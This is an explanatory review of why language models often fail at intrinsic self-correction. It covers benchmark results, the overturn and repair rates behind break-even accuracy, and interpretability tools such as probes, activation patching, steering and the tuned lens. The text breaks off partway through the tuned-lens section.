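# Why language models fail to correct their own answers, and how interpretability methods diagnose the failures

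## What self-correction is, and the tools for looking inside a model

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Self-correction means having the model revise its own answer. In the simplest version, the model answers a question, and then the user (or a script) asks it to review and improve the answer. Researchers widely took up the idea in 2022 and 2023, partly because it needs no retraining and partly because it seemed safe to assume that recognising a mistake is easier than avoiding it. In practice, models often keep wrong answers and abandon right ones. Interpretability research, which studies the computations inside a model as well as its output, offers ways to find out why.

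*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes the usual self-correction procedure in three steps. The model writes an initial response, and then writes feedback on it. Finally, it writes a refined response, with the question, the initial response and the feedback in the prompt. Some versions skip the feedback and just ask the model for a better answer.

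The source of the feedback matters most. In intrinsic self-correction, the model revises its answer using only its own abilities, with no outside information about whether the answer was right. For example, a model might reread a program it wrote and try to fix it. If someone runs the program and pastes the error message into the prompt, the model has external feedback, which makes it a different task. Search results and the correct answer from a test's answer key are also external feedback, though ordinary users don't have an answer key.

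### The early results, and where they came from

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known form of intrinsic self-correction. One model drafts an answer, then criticises and rewrites it for up to four rounds, with every earlier draft and criticism kept in the prompt. Madaan and colleagues reported an average improvement of about 20 percentage points across seven tasks and three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4). The gains varied widely by task. GPT-4's score for writing dialogue, based on which reply a judge preferred, rose from 25.4 to 74.6, but no model gained more than 0.2 points on school mathematics. They attributed this to the feedback, because ChatGPT responded "everything looks good" to 94% of the maths answers. When an outside source flagged the wrong answers, the maths gains rose above 5%.

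*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to agents, which are models that act over many steps in a game or a programming environment. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short note on what went wrong, and the note goes into the prompt for the next attempt. Reflexion solved 91% of the exercises in HumanEval, a set of Python problems, compared with 80% for GPT-4, the previous best. It also completed 130 of 134 household chores in a text game. However, the agents achieved these results with feedback from their environment. On HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, the model learned after every attempt whether it had succeeded, from an automatic comparison with the correct answer.

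Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) focused on that detail in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They asked why a model that can correct its answer does not give the correct answer the first time. They used three datasets on which earlier work had reported large gains: GSM8K (school word problems), CommonSenseQA (everyday questions with five options each) and HotpotQA (questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles). The models answered, reviewed their answers and answered again, for at most two rounds. In one condition, the researchers used the correct label to decide when to stop, as in the earlier work. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer.

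| Model | Dataset | First answer | Correct label decides when to stop | No label, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

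Every accuracy figure rises with the label and falls without it. Part of the rise is guaranteed, because the loop stops as soon as an answer is right, so a right answer can never be changed to a wrong one. The label also reveals when an answer is wrong, which on a five-option question leaves four options. Two different random guesses among those four would include the right answer half the time, which would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA from 75.8% to about 87.9%. Its actual accuracy with the label was 89.7%, only about 1.8 points higher.

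The falls in the last column also need careful reading, because some come from small samples. Huang and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 on the full GSM8K and CommonSenseQA sets, which have more than 1,200 questions each, but to save money they gave the other models only 200 questions per dataset. HotpotQA had only 100. GPT-4's drop on CommonSenseQA is therefore four questions. It is safer to conclude that self-correction didn't help the stronger models than that it harmed them. It clearly harmed the weaker ones. Llama-2, an open model from Meta, fell from 62.0% to 36.5% on GSM8K.

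One such reversal began with a question about how much Terry spends on yogurt in 30 days if he eats two a day and four cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly calculated $2.50 a day and $75 in all. When told to review its answer and find problems with it, the model again calculated $2.50 a day, but multiplied by 15 (the number of packs) instead of 30 (the number of days). It apologised and changed its answer to $37.50. Asking a model to "find problems" suggests that there are some, but none of the more neutral wordings that Huang and colleagues tried on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 raised accuracy above that of the first answer. They concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

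Huang and colleagues found two further flaws in the case for self-correction. The first is that reviewing an answer takes several calls to the model, which might be better used elsewhere. In multi-agent debate, where several copies of a model criticise one another's answers, nine responses per question gave 83.0% accuracy on GSM8K, while taking the most common of nine independent answers gave 88.2%. The second flaw was a weak initial prompt. One Self-Refine task asked for a text containing all of 20 to 30 given words, but the first prompt didn't make clear that all of them had to appear. The feedback prompt implied it, and coverage rose from 44.0% to 67.0%. When they put the requirement in the first prompt, using a later version of the model, coverage was 81.8% before self-correction, which then lowered it to 75.1%.

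Kamoi and colleagues found that problems like these were common. They call a test unrealistic if it uses information that nobody would have in real use, such as the answer key, and unfair if the first answer comes from a worse prompt than the researchers could easily have written. Reflexion's HotpotQA test was unrealistic. Self-Refine had unfair tests, since some of its first prompts contained examples with wrong labels. Work on removing toxic language had a similar fault, because the first prompt often did not ask for harmless text. Kamoi and colleagues concluded that no major study had shown models correcting themselves through their own prompted feedback in general tasks under fair conditions. They allowed for exceptions where checking is much easier than answering. For example, if a model lists politicians born in New York, it can check each name separately. They also found wide agreement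 that models revise well when the feedback is reliable, so the main difficulty is producing that feedback.

That verdict covered work up to May 2024, and results from newer models have weakened it. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models on logic puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, and a second pass removed about 66% of the errors on average. Results on other tasks look worse. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 29 open-weight models and found that revising every answer lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on a reading-comprehension test. Any net change in accuracy combines the overturn rate (the share of right answers that become wrong) and the repair rate (the share of wrong answers that become right).

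### How a model produces an answer

Understanding why a revision goes wrong requires a rough picture of how a language model works. The description below covers only the minimum. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives a full technical account.

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, 1,600 of them in the early model GPT-2 XL, that encodes which token it is and where it stands. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. The list for one position in the text at one layer is a hidden state. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability, write the step from one layer to the next in roughly this way:

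$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$. Each layer adds to the previous hidden state, so the hidden state is a running total of the layers' contributions. Researchers call it the residual stream. It makes the model easier to study because one can examine what each component added.

The term $\text{Attn}_\ell$ is the sum of the contributions from the layer's many attention heads, which run in parallel. Each head moves information between positions. It computes a weight for every token up to and including the current one, then adds a mixture of their information to the current position according to those weights. The term $\text{MLP}_\ell$ comes from a small network (a multilayer perceptron) that processes each position separately and often retrieves facts.

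After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. Papers usually report the logarithm of a probability, the log-probability, because the log-probabilities of successive tokens add up to that of the whole answer. A probability of 0.8 has a log-probability of about −0.22, and a probability of 0.01 has one of about −4.6, so a value closer to zero means a more probable token.

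A decoding method chooses each token from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same answer. Random sampling instead draws a token according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less probable ones. Temperature 0 amounts to greedy decoding. Under random sampling, a model asked to correct itself may give a different second answer by chance alone. Huang and colleagues sampled GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at temperature 1, so chance may account for some of those reversals. They ran Llama-2 at temperature 0, so random sampling can't explain its collapse.

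The model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the whole process for the next one. It cannot go back and erase what it has written. When a user asks for a recheck, the first answer and the request are both part of the prompt. Any review of the old answer has to happen at the new positions, using information that attention heads bring forward from the old ones.

### Probes, patching and steering

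A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property from a model's hidden states. To train one to read whether an answer is correct, researchers have the model answer many questions, record the hidden state at the end of each answer, and label each answer right or wrong. Training then finds one weight for each number in the hidden state, so that the weighted sum is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. For example, suppose a toy model's hidden states have only two numbers, the weights are 0.5 and −1, and the probe classifies an answer as right when the sum is above zero. A hidden state of (3, 1) scores 0.5 and is classified as right, while (1, 2) scores −1.5 and is classified as wrong.

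The usual measure of a probe is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. For example, if two right answers score 0.5 and 2.0 and two wrong ones score −1.5 and 1.0, the probe orders three of the four possible pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. Accuracy can be misleading when most answers are right. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a probe that labels every answer "right" is 90% accurate, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

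A good probe shows that the information can be read from the model, but Barez and colleagues stress that this does not mean the model uses it. The information may be left over from an earlier step, with no later layer depending on it. The probe may also be detecting something that merely correlates with correctness, such as the length of the answer. One safeguard is to train a second probe on randomly assigned labels. If it does nearly as well, the original result means little.

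Activation patching directly tests whether a model uses the information in an internal activation. It copies the activation from one run of the model into another and checks whether the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the method with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". In the clean run, the model completes the Colosseum prompt with "Rome", and the researcher saves its hidden states. In the corrupted run, it completes the Louvre prompt with "Paris". In the patched run, the researcher runs the Louvre prompt again but replaces one hidden state with the corresponding one from the Colosseum run. If the output changes to "Rome", that hidden state carried the information about the landmark. Repeating this for every layer and position shows where the information is located.

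Usually the output swings only part of the way. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, measures the effect as a fraction:

$$\text{restored} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

Each term is a performance score from one of the three runs. For the landmarks, the score could be the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris". If this difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run, the patch has restored half of the clean behaviour, since (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5.

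The direction of copying changes what a patch can show. Copying an activation from the clean run into the corrupted one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while the reverse tests whether it is necessary to keep it. Heimersheim and Nanda show why these tests often disagree. If a behaviour needs two components at once, restoring only one won't bring it back, but breaking either will stop it. Some models also have backup heads, which take over when a researcher disables the usual one, so an important component can look unnecessary. Patching also detects only what differs between the two prompts. The Colosseum and the Louvre are both landmarks, so patching between prompts about them won't reveal the parts of the model that deal with landmarks in general.

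Steering adds a fixed direction to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes a simple method: the model runs on two contrasting prompts, one set of activations is subtracted from the other, and the difference is multiplied by a chosen strength and added at a layer while the model processes a different prompt. Middle layers worked best. Other researchers average the activations over many prompts on each side. In the toy model with two numbers, suppose the hidden states average (3, 1) when the model refuses a request and (1, 1) when it complies. The refusal direction is then (2, 0). Adding half of it to a hidden state of (1, 4) gives (2, 4), which should make a refusal more likely, and subtracting it should do the opposite. In real models, such directions strongly change how often the model refuses. If steering along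 a direction reliably changes a behaviour, that is evidence that the direction causally influences it. Barez and colleagues warn that this does not yet explain the behaviour, since the added numbers may disturb several processes at once, and a direction that works on one task may fail on another.

### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

A model may fail to correct a wrong answer on review for two broad reasons. It may lack the knowledge, meaning that nothing in its hidden states distinguishes the right answer from the wrong one, or it may have the information without that information affecting what it writes. The two cases look identical from the output alone. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024) separates them for factual questions, using prompts that include several false answers, such as Berlin for the capital of France.

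There is decent evidence that models have unused knowledge, meaning information about correctness in their hidden states that their answers don't reflect. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), a model answered each question several times, and a probe chose the answer whose hidden states looked most like those of a correct one. Accuracy rose on every task. The largest gains, 30 to 40 points in some cases, came on questions where the model showed no preference for the right answer, either because it mostly answered wrongly or because it spread its answers over several candidates.

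The probe can only choose a right answer if the model produced one in at least one of its attempts, so the result does not cover questions that the model always gets wrong. The probe also learned from correct labels, which a model reviewing its own work does not have. The maths result from Self-Refine, where an outside flag on the wrong answers was enough to raise the score, is also open to interpretation. The models may have been able to fix their errors and needed only a prompt to try, or some second attempts may have been right by chance, like guesses on a multiple-choice test.

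*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) divides the task further into detecting an error, locating it and correcting it. Knowledge can be missing or unused at any of these steps. If it is missing, the model needs external feedback or more training, and rewording the request will not help. If it is present but unused, the fault lies somewhere between the hidden state that carries it and the output token, and researchers can search for it with patching and steering.

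## How self-correction is scored, and when it helps

Whether a second pass raises accuracy depends on three numbers: the accuracy of the first answers ($A$), the overturn rate ($o$) and the repair rate ($r$). The right answers after revision are the right ones that survived plus the wrong ones that the model repaired, so the new accuracy is

$$A' = A(1-o) + (1-A)r$$

The revision gains $(1-A)r$ and loses $Ao$. Correction helps only if the gain is larger, which means that

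$$\frac{r}{o} > \frac{A}{1-A}$$

The right-hand side is the number of right first answers for every wrong one.

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions, and both overturn 10% of their right answers and repair 30% of their wrong ones. The weaker model starts with 60 right answers. It loses 6 of them and repairs 12 of its 40 wrong ones, so it finishes with 66. The stronger model starts with 90. It loses 9 and repairs only 3 of its 10 wrong ones, so it finishes with 84. The two models review equally well, but the stronger one's score falls because it has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to repair.

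The more accurate a model's first answers are, the higher its repair rate must be relative to its overturn rate to avoid losing accuracy. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) calculates that the repair rate must be 3 times the overturn rate for a model that starts at 75% accuracy, and 19 times for one that starts at 95%. A model that starts at 95% and overturns more than one in 19 of its right answers will lose accuracy even if it repairs every wrong one.

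Most early papers reported only accuracy before and after self-correction, which doesn't show how often a model repaired wrong answers or overturned right ones. Reitich went back to the GPT-4 result on school mathematics from Huang and colleagues, where one round of self-correction lowered the number of right answers from 191 to 183 out of 200. Only nine answers were wrong at the start, so GPT-4 could have repaired anywhere from none to all of them, and must have overturned between 8 and 17 right ones.

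### Measured rates

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, measured both rates for 11 models. They call $1-o$ the confidence level and $r$ the critique score, although both are just frequencies. They prompted revisions only by asking the question again. Across GSM8K, MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), accuracy rose in 24 of the 33 combinations of model and dataset, usually by less than three points. GPT-4 Turbo was the only model whose accuracy fell on all three datasets.

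Self-correction lowered GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K because its initial accuracy was so high. It fixed 23.9% of its wrong answers and changed 3.2% of its right ones to wrong, a ratio of about 7.5. Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, had a lower ratio of about 5.4. But GPT-4 Turbo started at 93.6% accuracy and needed a ratio of 14.6 to break even, so it fell to 92.1%. Llama started at 71.0%, needed only 2.4, and rose to 78.1%.

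To compare models with different starting points, Yang and colleagues proposed a single score that measures where the second accuracy falls between a lower bound of $A^2$ and an upper bound of $2A - A^2$. A score of 0.5 means accuracy did not change. On the figures above, Llama scores about 0.67 and GPT-4 Turbo about 0.37. The score is convenient, but it again combines the two rates into one number.

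The two rates tend to move together. When Yang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B a prompt that encouraged confidence, its average overturn rate fell from 9.1% to 3.8%, but its repair rate also fell, from 29.3% to 14.6%. A prompt that encouraged criticism raised the repair rate to 48.7% and the overturn rate to 32.2%. The prompts mostly changed how often the model switched answers, and did little to improve its choice of which answers to switch.

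An extreme case came from their training experiments with Llama 2 7B. One version, trained only on examples in which the first answer was wrong, repaired 98.9% of its wrong answers on BoolQ but also overturned 98.7% of its right ones. It had learned to swap yes and no, and its accuracy fell from 58.8% to 41.5%. When the model was trained on a mixture of right and wrong first answers, revision raised its accuracy from 62.4% to 74.0%. The trade-off between repairing wrong answers and keeping right ones is therefore not inevitable, though prompting alone did not avoid it.

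### What happens over repeated rounds

If the rates stay the same from round to round, accuracy settles where the gains equal the losses. Setting $(1-A)r = Ao$ gives the limit:

$$A_\infty = \frac{r}{r+o}$$

This limit is also the break-even accuracy, so a model that starts below it improves and one that starts above it gets worse. With the invented rates of 10% and 30%, the limit is 75%. Over three rounds, the weaker model goes from 60% to 66%, 69.6% and 71.8%, while the stronger one goes from 90% to 84%, 80.4% and 78.2%. Each round multiplies the distance to the limit by $1-o-r$, which is 0.6 here.

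Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived and tested this result in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. They estimated the two rates from a single round, used them to predict the accuracy curve, and then ran five rounds on a selection of eight models and eight datasets. The predicted curves closely matched the measured ones, and accuracy approached the limit without passing it. In another experiment, they gave Llama 3 8B sets of first answers that were 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% correct, and its accuracy converged to the same value each time. The theory also covers failures, such as when they asked the same model "Are you sure?" on GSM8K. The limit was below the model's initial accuracy, and accuracy fell towards that limit.

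The fit is good evidence that the formula describes those experiments, though Yang and colleagues judged it by overlaying the curves. They also showed the model only its latest answer in each round, so earlier rounds could not influence it as they would in an ordinary conversation. Most importantly, a constant average rate doesn't mean that every question has the same rate. Some wrong answers may be easy to repair and others nearly impossible.

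In Reitich's experiments, one model solved arithmetic problems at five levels of nesting with the help of another model's worked solution. Rates averaged over all the levels predicted overall accuracy to within about 0.8 points. When the same rates were used to predict accuracy at each level, the average error was 7.1 points, compared with 3.8 points for rates measured separately at each level. Rates from an easy test may therefore predict accuracy poorly on a hard one.

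The limit also explains why early studies found large gains when they used correct labels. These studies used the label to determine when to stop revising, so the overturn rate was zero and the limit was 100% for any repair rate above zero.

### Do stronger models make errors that are harder to fix?

The formula treats the repair rate as independent of the first accuracy, but the two may be linked. Li tested this with DeepSeek-Chat, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku on 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems. Li gave each model its own wrong solutions and, in separate conditions, asked it to judge whether the solution was correct, to check and correct it, or to correct it with a hint about where the error was. The hint came from the model's own attempt to locate the error.

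| Model | First accuracy | Wrong answers | Detected | Repaired | Repaired with hint | Repaired within three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% | 67.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% | 60.8% |

The strongest model repaired the smallest share of its errors. Li explains this with the error depth hypothesis, which holds that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors. A weak model often makes arithmetic mistakes, which it can fix by recalculating. A strong model rarely makes them, so a larger share of its errors come from misunderstanding the problem, and it is likely to misunderstand it again.

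This could produce the pattern even if the models were equally good at self-correction. Suppose a weak model makes 25 slips and misses 5 questions it can't solve, while a strong model makes 5 slips and misses the same 5 questions. If both repair 40% of their slips and nothing else, the weak model repairs 10 of 30 errors (33%) and the strong one 2 of 10 (20%).

The evidence for this hypothesis is weak. DeepSeek made only 30 errors, and with three more repairs it would have matched GPT-3.5. The 95% confidence interval for its repair rate runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the rates of both other models. Li's classification does fit the hypothesis, since calculation errors made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's. But each model classified its own errors, and a model that misunderstands a problem can't reliably identify that as its error.

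If all of a model's errors were equally easy to repair, and repaired answers stayed repaired, three repeated rounds would fix a share of $1-(1-r)^3$. The predicted share is 61% for GPT-3.5 and 64% for Claude, both fairly close to what Li measured. For DeepSeek it is 42%, but the model fixed only 20% and gained nothing after the first round. This would be expected if DeepSeek could not fix most of its remaining errors. The evidence is only suggestive, because the sample is small and the repeated rounds used a different procedure from the single round.

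Results from other models are mixed. The 2024 data from Yang and colleagues include four pairs of a weaker and a stronger model from the same developer, each tested on three datasets. The stronger model repaired a smaller share of its errors in 5 of the 12 comparisons and a larger share in 7. On GSM8K, the source of Li's problems, it repaired a smaller share in three of the four pairs. The hypothesis may well hold for school mathematics, where strong models have few slips left to fix, but not elsewhere. Comparing models on questions that both got wrong would be a better test.

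In Li's tests, Claude recognised only 15 of its 148 wrong solutions as wrong, yet it corrected 43 when asked to check them. At least 28 of the solutions it corrected were therefore ones it did not flag in the detection test. Claude may have solved those problems again and happened to get them right, so a correction does not prove that the model noticed an error. The hints lowered the correction rate for GPT-3.5 and Claude, perhaps because they pointed to the wrong step. DeepSeek corrected more answers with the hints, but only three more.

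Li tested only wrong answers, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the models overturned right answers and can't show whether self-correction would have helped overall. DeepSeek corrected 5 wrong answers, but overturning just 5 of its 470 right ones would have canceled that gain.

### The case for neutral prompts and zero temperature

In *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) blame the earlier failures on how researchers ran the tests. They argue that self-correction works if the prompt is neutral and the temperature is zero.

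Their argument about temperature concerns the moment when the model decides whether its first answer was right. Let $p$ be the probability of the verdict "right" at temperature 1. At temperature $T$ it becomes

$$p_T = \frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T} + (1-p)^{1/T}}$$

If $p$ is 0.7, the model approves its answer 70% of the time at temperature 1, about 84% of the time at 0.5, and always as the temperature approaches zero. A low temperature therefore makes the model less likely to reject a good answer by chance. It helps only when the more probable verdict is correct, because lowering the temperature makes that verdict more likely even when it is wrong.

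The effect of self-correction depended on the model. With the first answers held fixed, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose by 0.1 points at temperature 0 and fell by 2.4 points at temperature 1. GPT-4 gained 3.5 points at both temperatures. Liu and colleagues think the order of the response explains the difference. GPT-3.5 tended to give its verdict first and then justify it, while GPT-4 reasoned first, which left little doubt about the verdict by the time it gave one.

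Wording mattered more. Liu and colleagues compared the prompt from Huang and colleagues, which tells the model to "find problems", with a prompt that asks whether the answer is correct, and with a neutral one that asks the model to verify that its response is the most appropriate answer. These are the results for GPT-3.5 on CommonsenseQA at temperature 0, where its first accuracy was 75.9%:

| Prompt | Overturned (of 927 right) | Repaired (of 294 wrong) | Accuracy after revision |
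|---|---|---|---|
| "Find problems" | 149 | 32 | 66.3% |
| Asks if the answer is correct | 57 | 16 | 72.6% |
| Neutral | 11 | 12 | 76.0% |

The collapse under the first prompt happened at temperature 0, so random sampling cannot be its main cause. The neutral prompt avoided the collapse because the model kept nearly all its original answers. The model also corrected fewer answers than it did under either of the other prompts, and the net gain was one question out of 1,221.

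Averaged over six datasets, the neutral prompt raised the accuracy of all four main models by between 0.6 and 1.1 points. Liu and colleagues found these gains statistically significant, but they are small for a procedure that takes three calls to the model. GPT-4's gain of 3.5 points on CommonsenseQA seems to reflect an unusually poor first attempt, in which 81% of its answers to a sample of 200 questions were correct. When Liu and colleagues generated new first answers at temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2, 84.5% to 86.5% were correct, and revision changed accuracy by at most half a point. On the full dataset, GPT-4's gain was also about half a point.

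These results contradict Huang and colleagues less than the two papers' titles suggest. Leading prompts can seriously reduce accuracy, and a neutral prompt avoids most of that loss. With a neutral prompt, the model rarely changes its answers and gains very little accuracy when it does.

### Larger gains on newer benchmarks

Some later studies report much bigger improvements. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced CorrectBench, which compares 11 correction methods on common sense, mathematics and programming, with about 100 questions from each of seven datasets. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, Self-Refine raised the models' average accuracy from 18.6% to 40.7%. Chain-of-Verification, in which the model writes and answers questions that check its draft, raised it to 37.4%. Both methods raised accuracy by 5 to 6 points on GSM8K. But a version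 of Reflexion without external tools lowered accuracy on five of six datasets, by 10 to 19 points.

The GPQA figure is suspect because the first answers scored 18.6%, while random guessing would score about 25% on GPQA's usual four-option questions. This suggests a problem other than lack of knowledge, such as answers in a format that the scoring program couldn't read. If so, a second pass could raise the score just by restating the same answers more clearly.

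*The Calibration Floor* (2026) splits a change in accuracy into a part due to better or worse content and a part due to format, meaning answers that the program fails to extract. Format accounted for most of the apparent effect of self-correction in models with up to 12 billion parameters and, provisionally, in one much larger model. This casts doubt on small gains in particular, including many of those above, because a few unreadable first answers could produce them.

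CorrectBench also gives both rates for one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Using Chain-of-Verification on three difficult datasets, it repaired 40.8% of its wrong answers and overturned 7.5% of its right ones. Tie and colleagues take this as a sign that self-correction is effective. The break-even formula gives a more mixed picture:

- On GPQA, the break-even accuracy is about 80%. Claude started at 32.3%, so the rates imply a gain of nearly 19 points.
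- On HotpotQA it is about 89%, and Claude started at 88.3%.
- On AQUA, a mathematics dataset, it is about 82%, and Claude started at 81.3%.

The model repaired 52% and 36% of its errors on the last two, but the expected gain on each is about 0.2 points. A similar ceiling may explain why DeepSeek-V3, which Tie and colleagues classify as a reasoning model, stayed close to its high initial accuracy on most tasks. They suggest that such models do much of their checking before giving their first answer.

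Stav and colleagues published the fullest measurements from 2026, including how many answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. The rates below are calculated from their results on the open-ended questions in BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Each model criticised its answer and then revised it, at temperature 0.

| Model | First accuracy | Overturn rate | Repair rate | Break-even accuracy | Second accuracy |
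|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 17.0% | 24% | 15% | 39% | 25.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28.8% | 24% | 14% | 37% | 31.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 35.3% | 7% | 22% | 76% | 47.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 38.2% | 25% | 24% | 49% | 43.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.9% | 0.5% | 9% | 95% | 82.3% |

All five improved, but for different reasons. Claude Haiku 4.5 overturned almost a quarter of its right answers and got away with it because it had so few. With the same rates and Gemini 3 Pro's first accuracy, it would have lost about 16 points. Gemini 3 Pro repaired the smallest share of its errors, as Li's hypothesis would predict, and gained only because it almost never abandoned a right answer. (On the logic puzzles, though, it repaired every one of its few errors, so even here the pattern depends on the task.)

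Accuracy can therefore rise even when a model judges its own answers badly. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 overturned 77% of its right answers, yet its accuracy rose from 11.0% to 13.5%. That change wasn't statistically significant, and a model that answered again at random might do as well. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with taking the most common of several independent answers, so even their clear gains don't show that reviewing an answer is the best use of the extra computation.

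Models can also fail to correct errors that have been pointed out to them. *CCTU* (2026) tested models that use software tools under strict rules, and gave them external feedback from a program that described each violation in detail. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65% of the violations, every other model corrected less than 60%, and OpenAI's o3 corrected only 19%. Reasoning at length before responding helped some models, but others corrected fewer violations, apparently because they used the extra reasoning to persist with a wrong approach.

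## Why being asked to recheck makes models change correct answers

Even a mild request to recheck can change a large share of a model's answers. In *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs’ Intrinsic Self-Correction*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked nine models 3,270 yes/no questions from BoolQ and followed every answer, right or wrong, with "Are you sure? Think and answer again." The models saw only the question, without the passage that normally comes with it, and could reply only "yes" or "no". In an earlier version of the paper, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) report a temperature of 0, so random sampling should explain few of the changes.

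| Model | First accuracy | Accuracy after recheck | Overturn rate | Repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 83.6% | 78.7% | 13.2% | 40.7% |
| o1-mini | 78.3% | 74.1% | 15.6% | 38.5% |
| GPT-4o | 84.1% | 79.2% | 11.3% | 29.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 74.6% | 62.5% | 34.0% | 52.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 79.7% | 78.1% | 7.9% | 23.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 78.2% | 69.0% | 28.5% | 59.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 49.2% | 58.8% | 67.7% |
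| Llama-3-8B | 70.4% | 50.1% | 58.2% | 69.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 61.5% | 52.8% | 26.5% | 19.8% |

Zhang and colleagues report the repair rates in an appendix. For seven of the models, applying the accuracy formula to the other columns gives rates within 0.3 points of those reported. For o1-preview and o1-mini, it gives slightly lower rates than reported, 37.4% and 36.9%.

On a yes/no question, switching corrects a wrong answer and spoils a right one. If a model switched without regard to correctness, its overturn rate (the share of right answers it switched) would equal its repair rate (the share of wrong answers it switched). Llama-3.1-8B came close to this. It switched about 61% of its answers, the wrong ones only slightly more often than the right ones, and ended up no more accurate than chance. Llama-2-7B switched right answers more often than wrong ones. GPT-4o switched only 14% of its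 answers and was 2.6 times as likely to switch a wrong one, so it could partly distinguish them. It still lost accuracy because it started with more than five right answers for every wrong one, and so spoiled more answers than it corrected.

Reasoning before answering doesn't reliably stop models from changing correct answers when asked to recheck. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 changed far fewer correct answers than V3, but both o1 models changed slightly more than GPT-4o.

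The exact wording doesn't explain the losses either. Zhang and colleagues tried four other prompts on eight of the models, and accuracy fell in all 32 cases. Three of these prompts were not intrinsic, because the user said the answer was wrong or proposed the other one. When the user proposed the other answer, Llama-3.1-8B overturned 93.8% of its right answers and GPT-4o overturned 5.2%. These results date from February 2025. In a few informal trials of a later GPT-4o, Zhang and colleagues saw fewer failures, and the model was more likely to keep whatever answer it had last given.

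When GPT-3.5 was asked to recheck ten times in one conversation, it changed its answer more than six times on 81.3% of the questions. It had switched only about 39% of its answers in the first round. At that rate it would have averaged about four changes in ten rounds, so it must have switched more often in later rounds. By contrast, Yang and colleagues found that answers converged steadily when they showed the model only its latest answer.

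### Reading the answer at each layer

Zhang and colleagues call this switching answer wavering, and they also looked for it inside the model, between one layer and the next. A model normally converts only its last hidden state into scores for words. Applying the same conversion to a middle layer often produces nonsense, because middle layers represent information differently. The tuned lens is a method that adds a translation step. Researchers train this step separately for each layer, so that the decoded prediction comes as close as possible to the one the model finally makes. The formula is

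$$\text{CS}_\ell = W_U \cdot \text{LayerNorm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

where $\text{CS}_\ell$ is the list of scores (Zhang and colleagues call them confidence scores) at layer $\ell$. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Take $h_\ell$, the hidden state after layer $\ell$ at the position where the model is about to answer.
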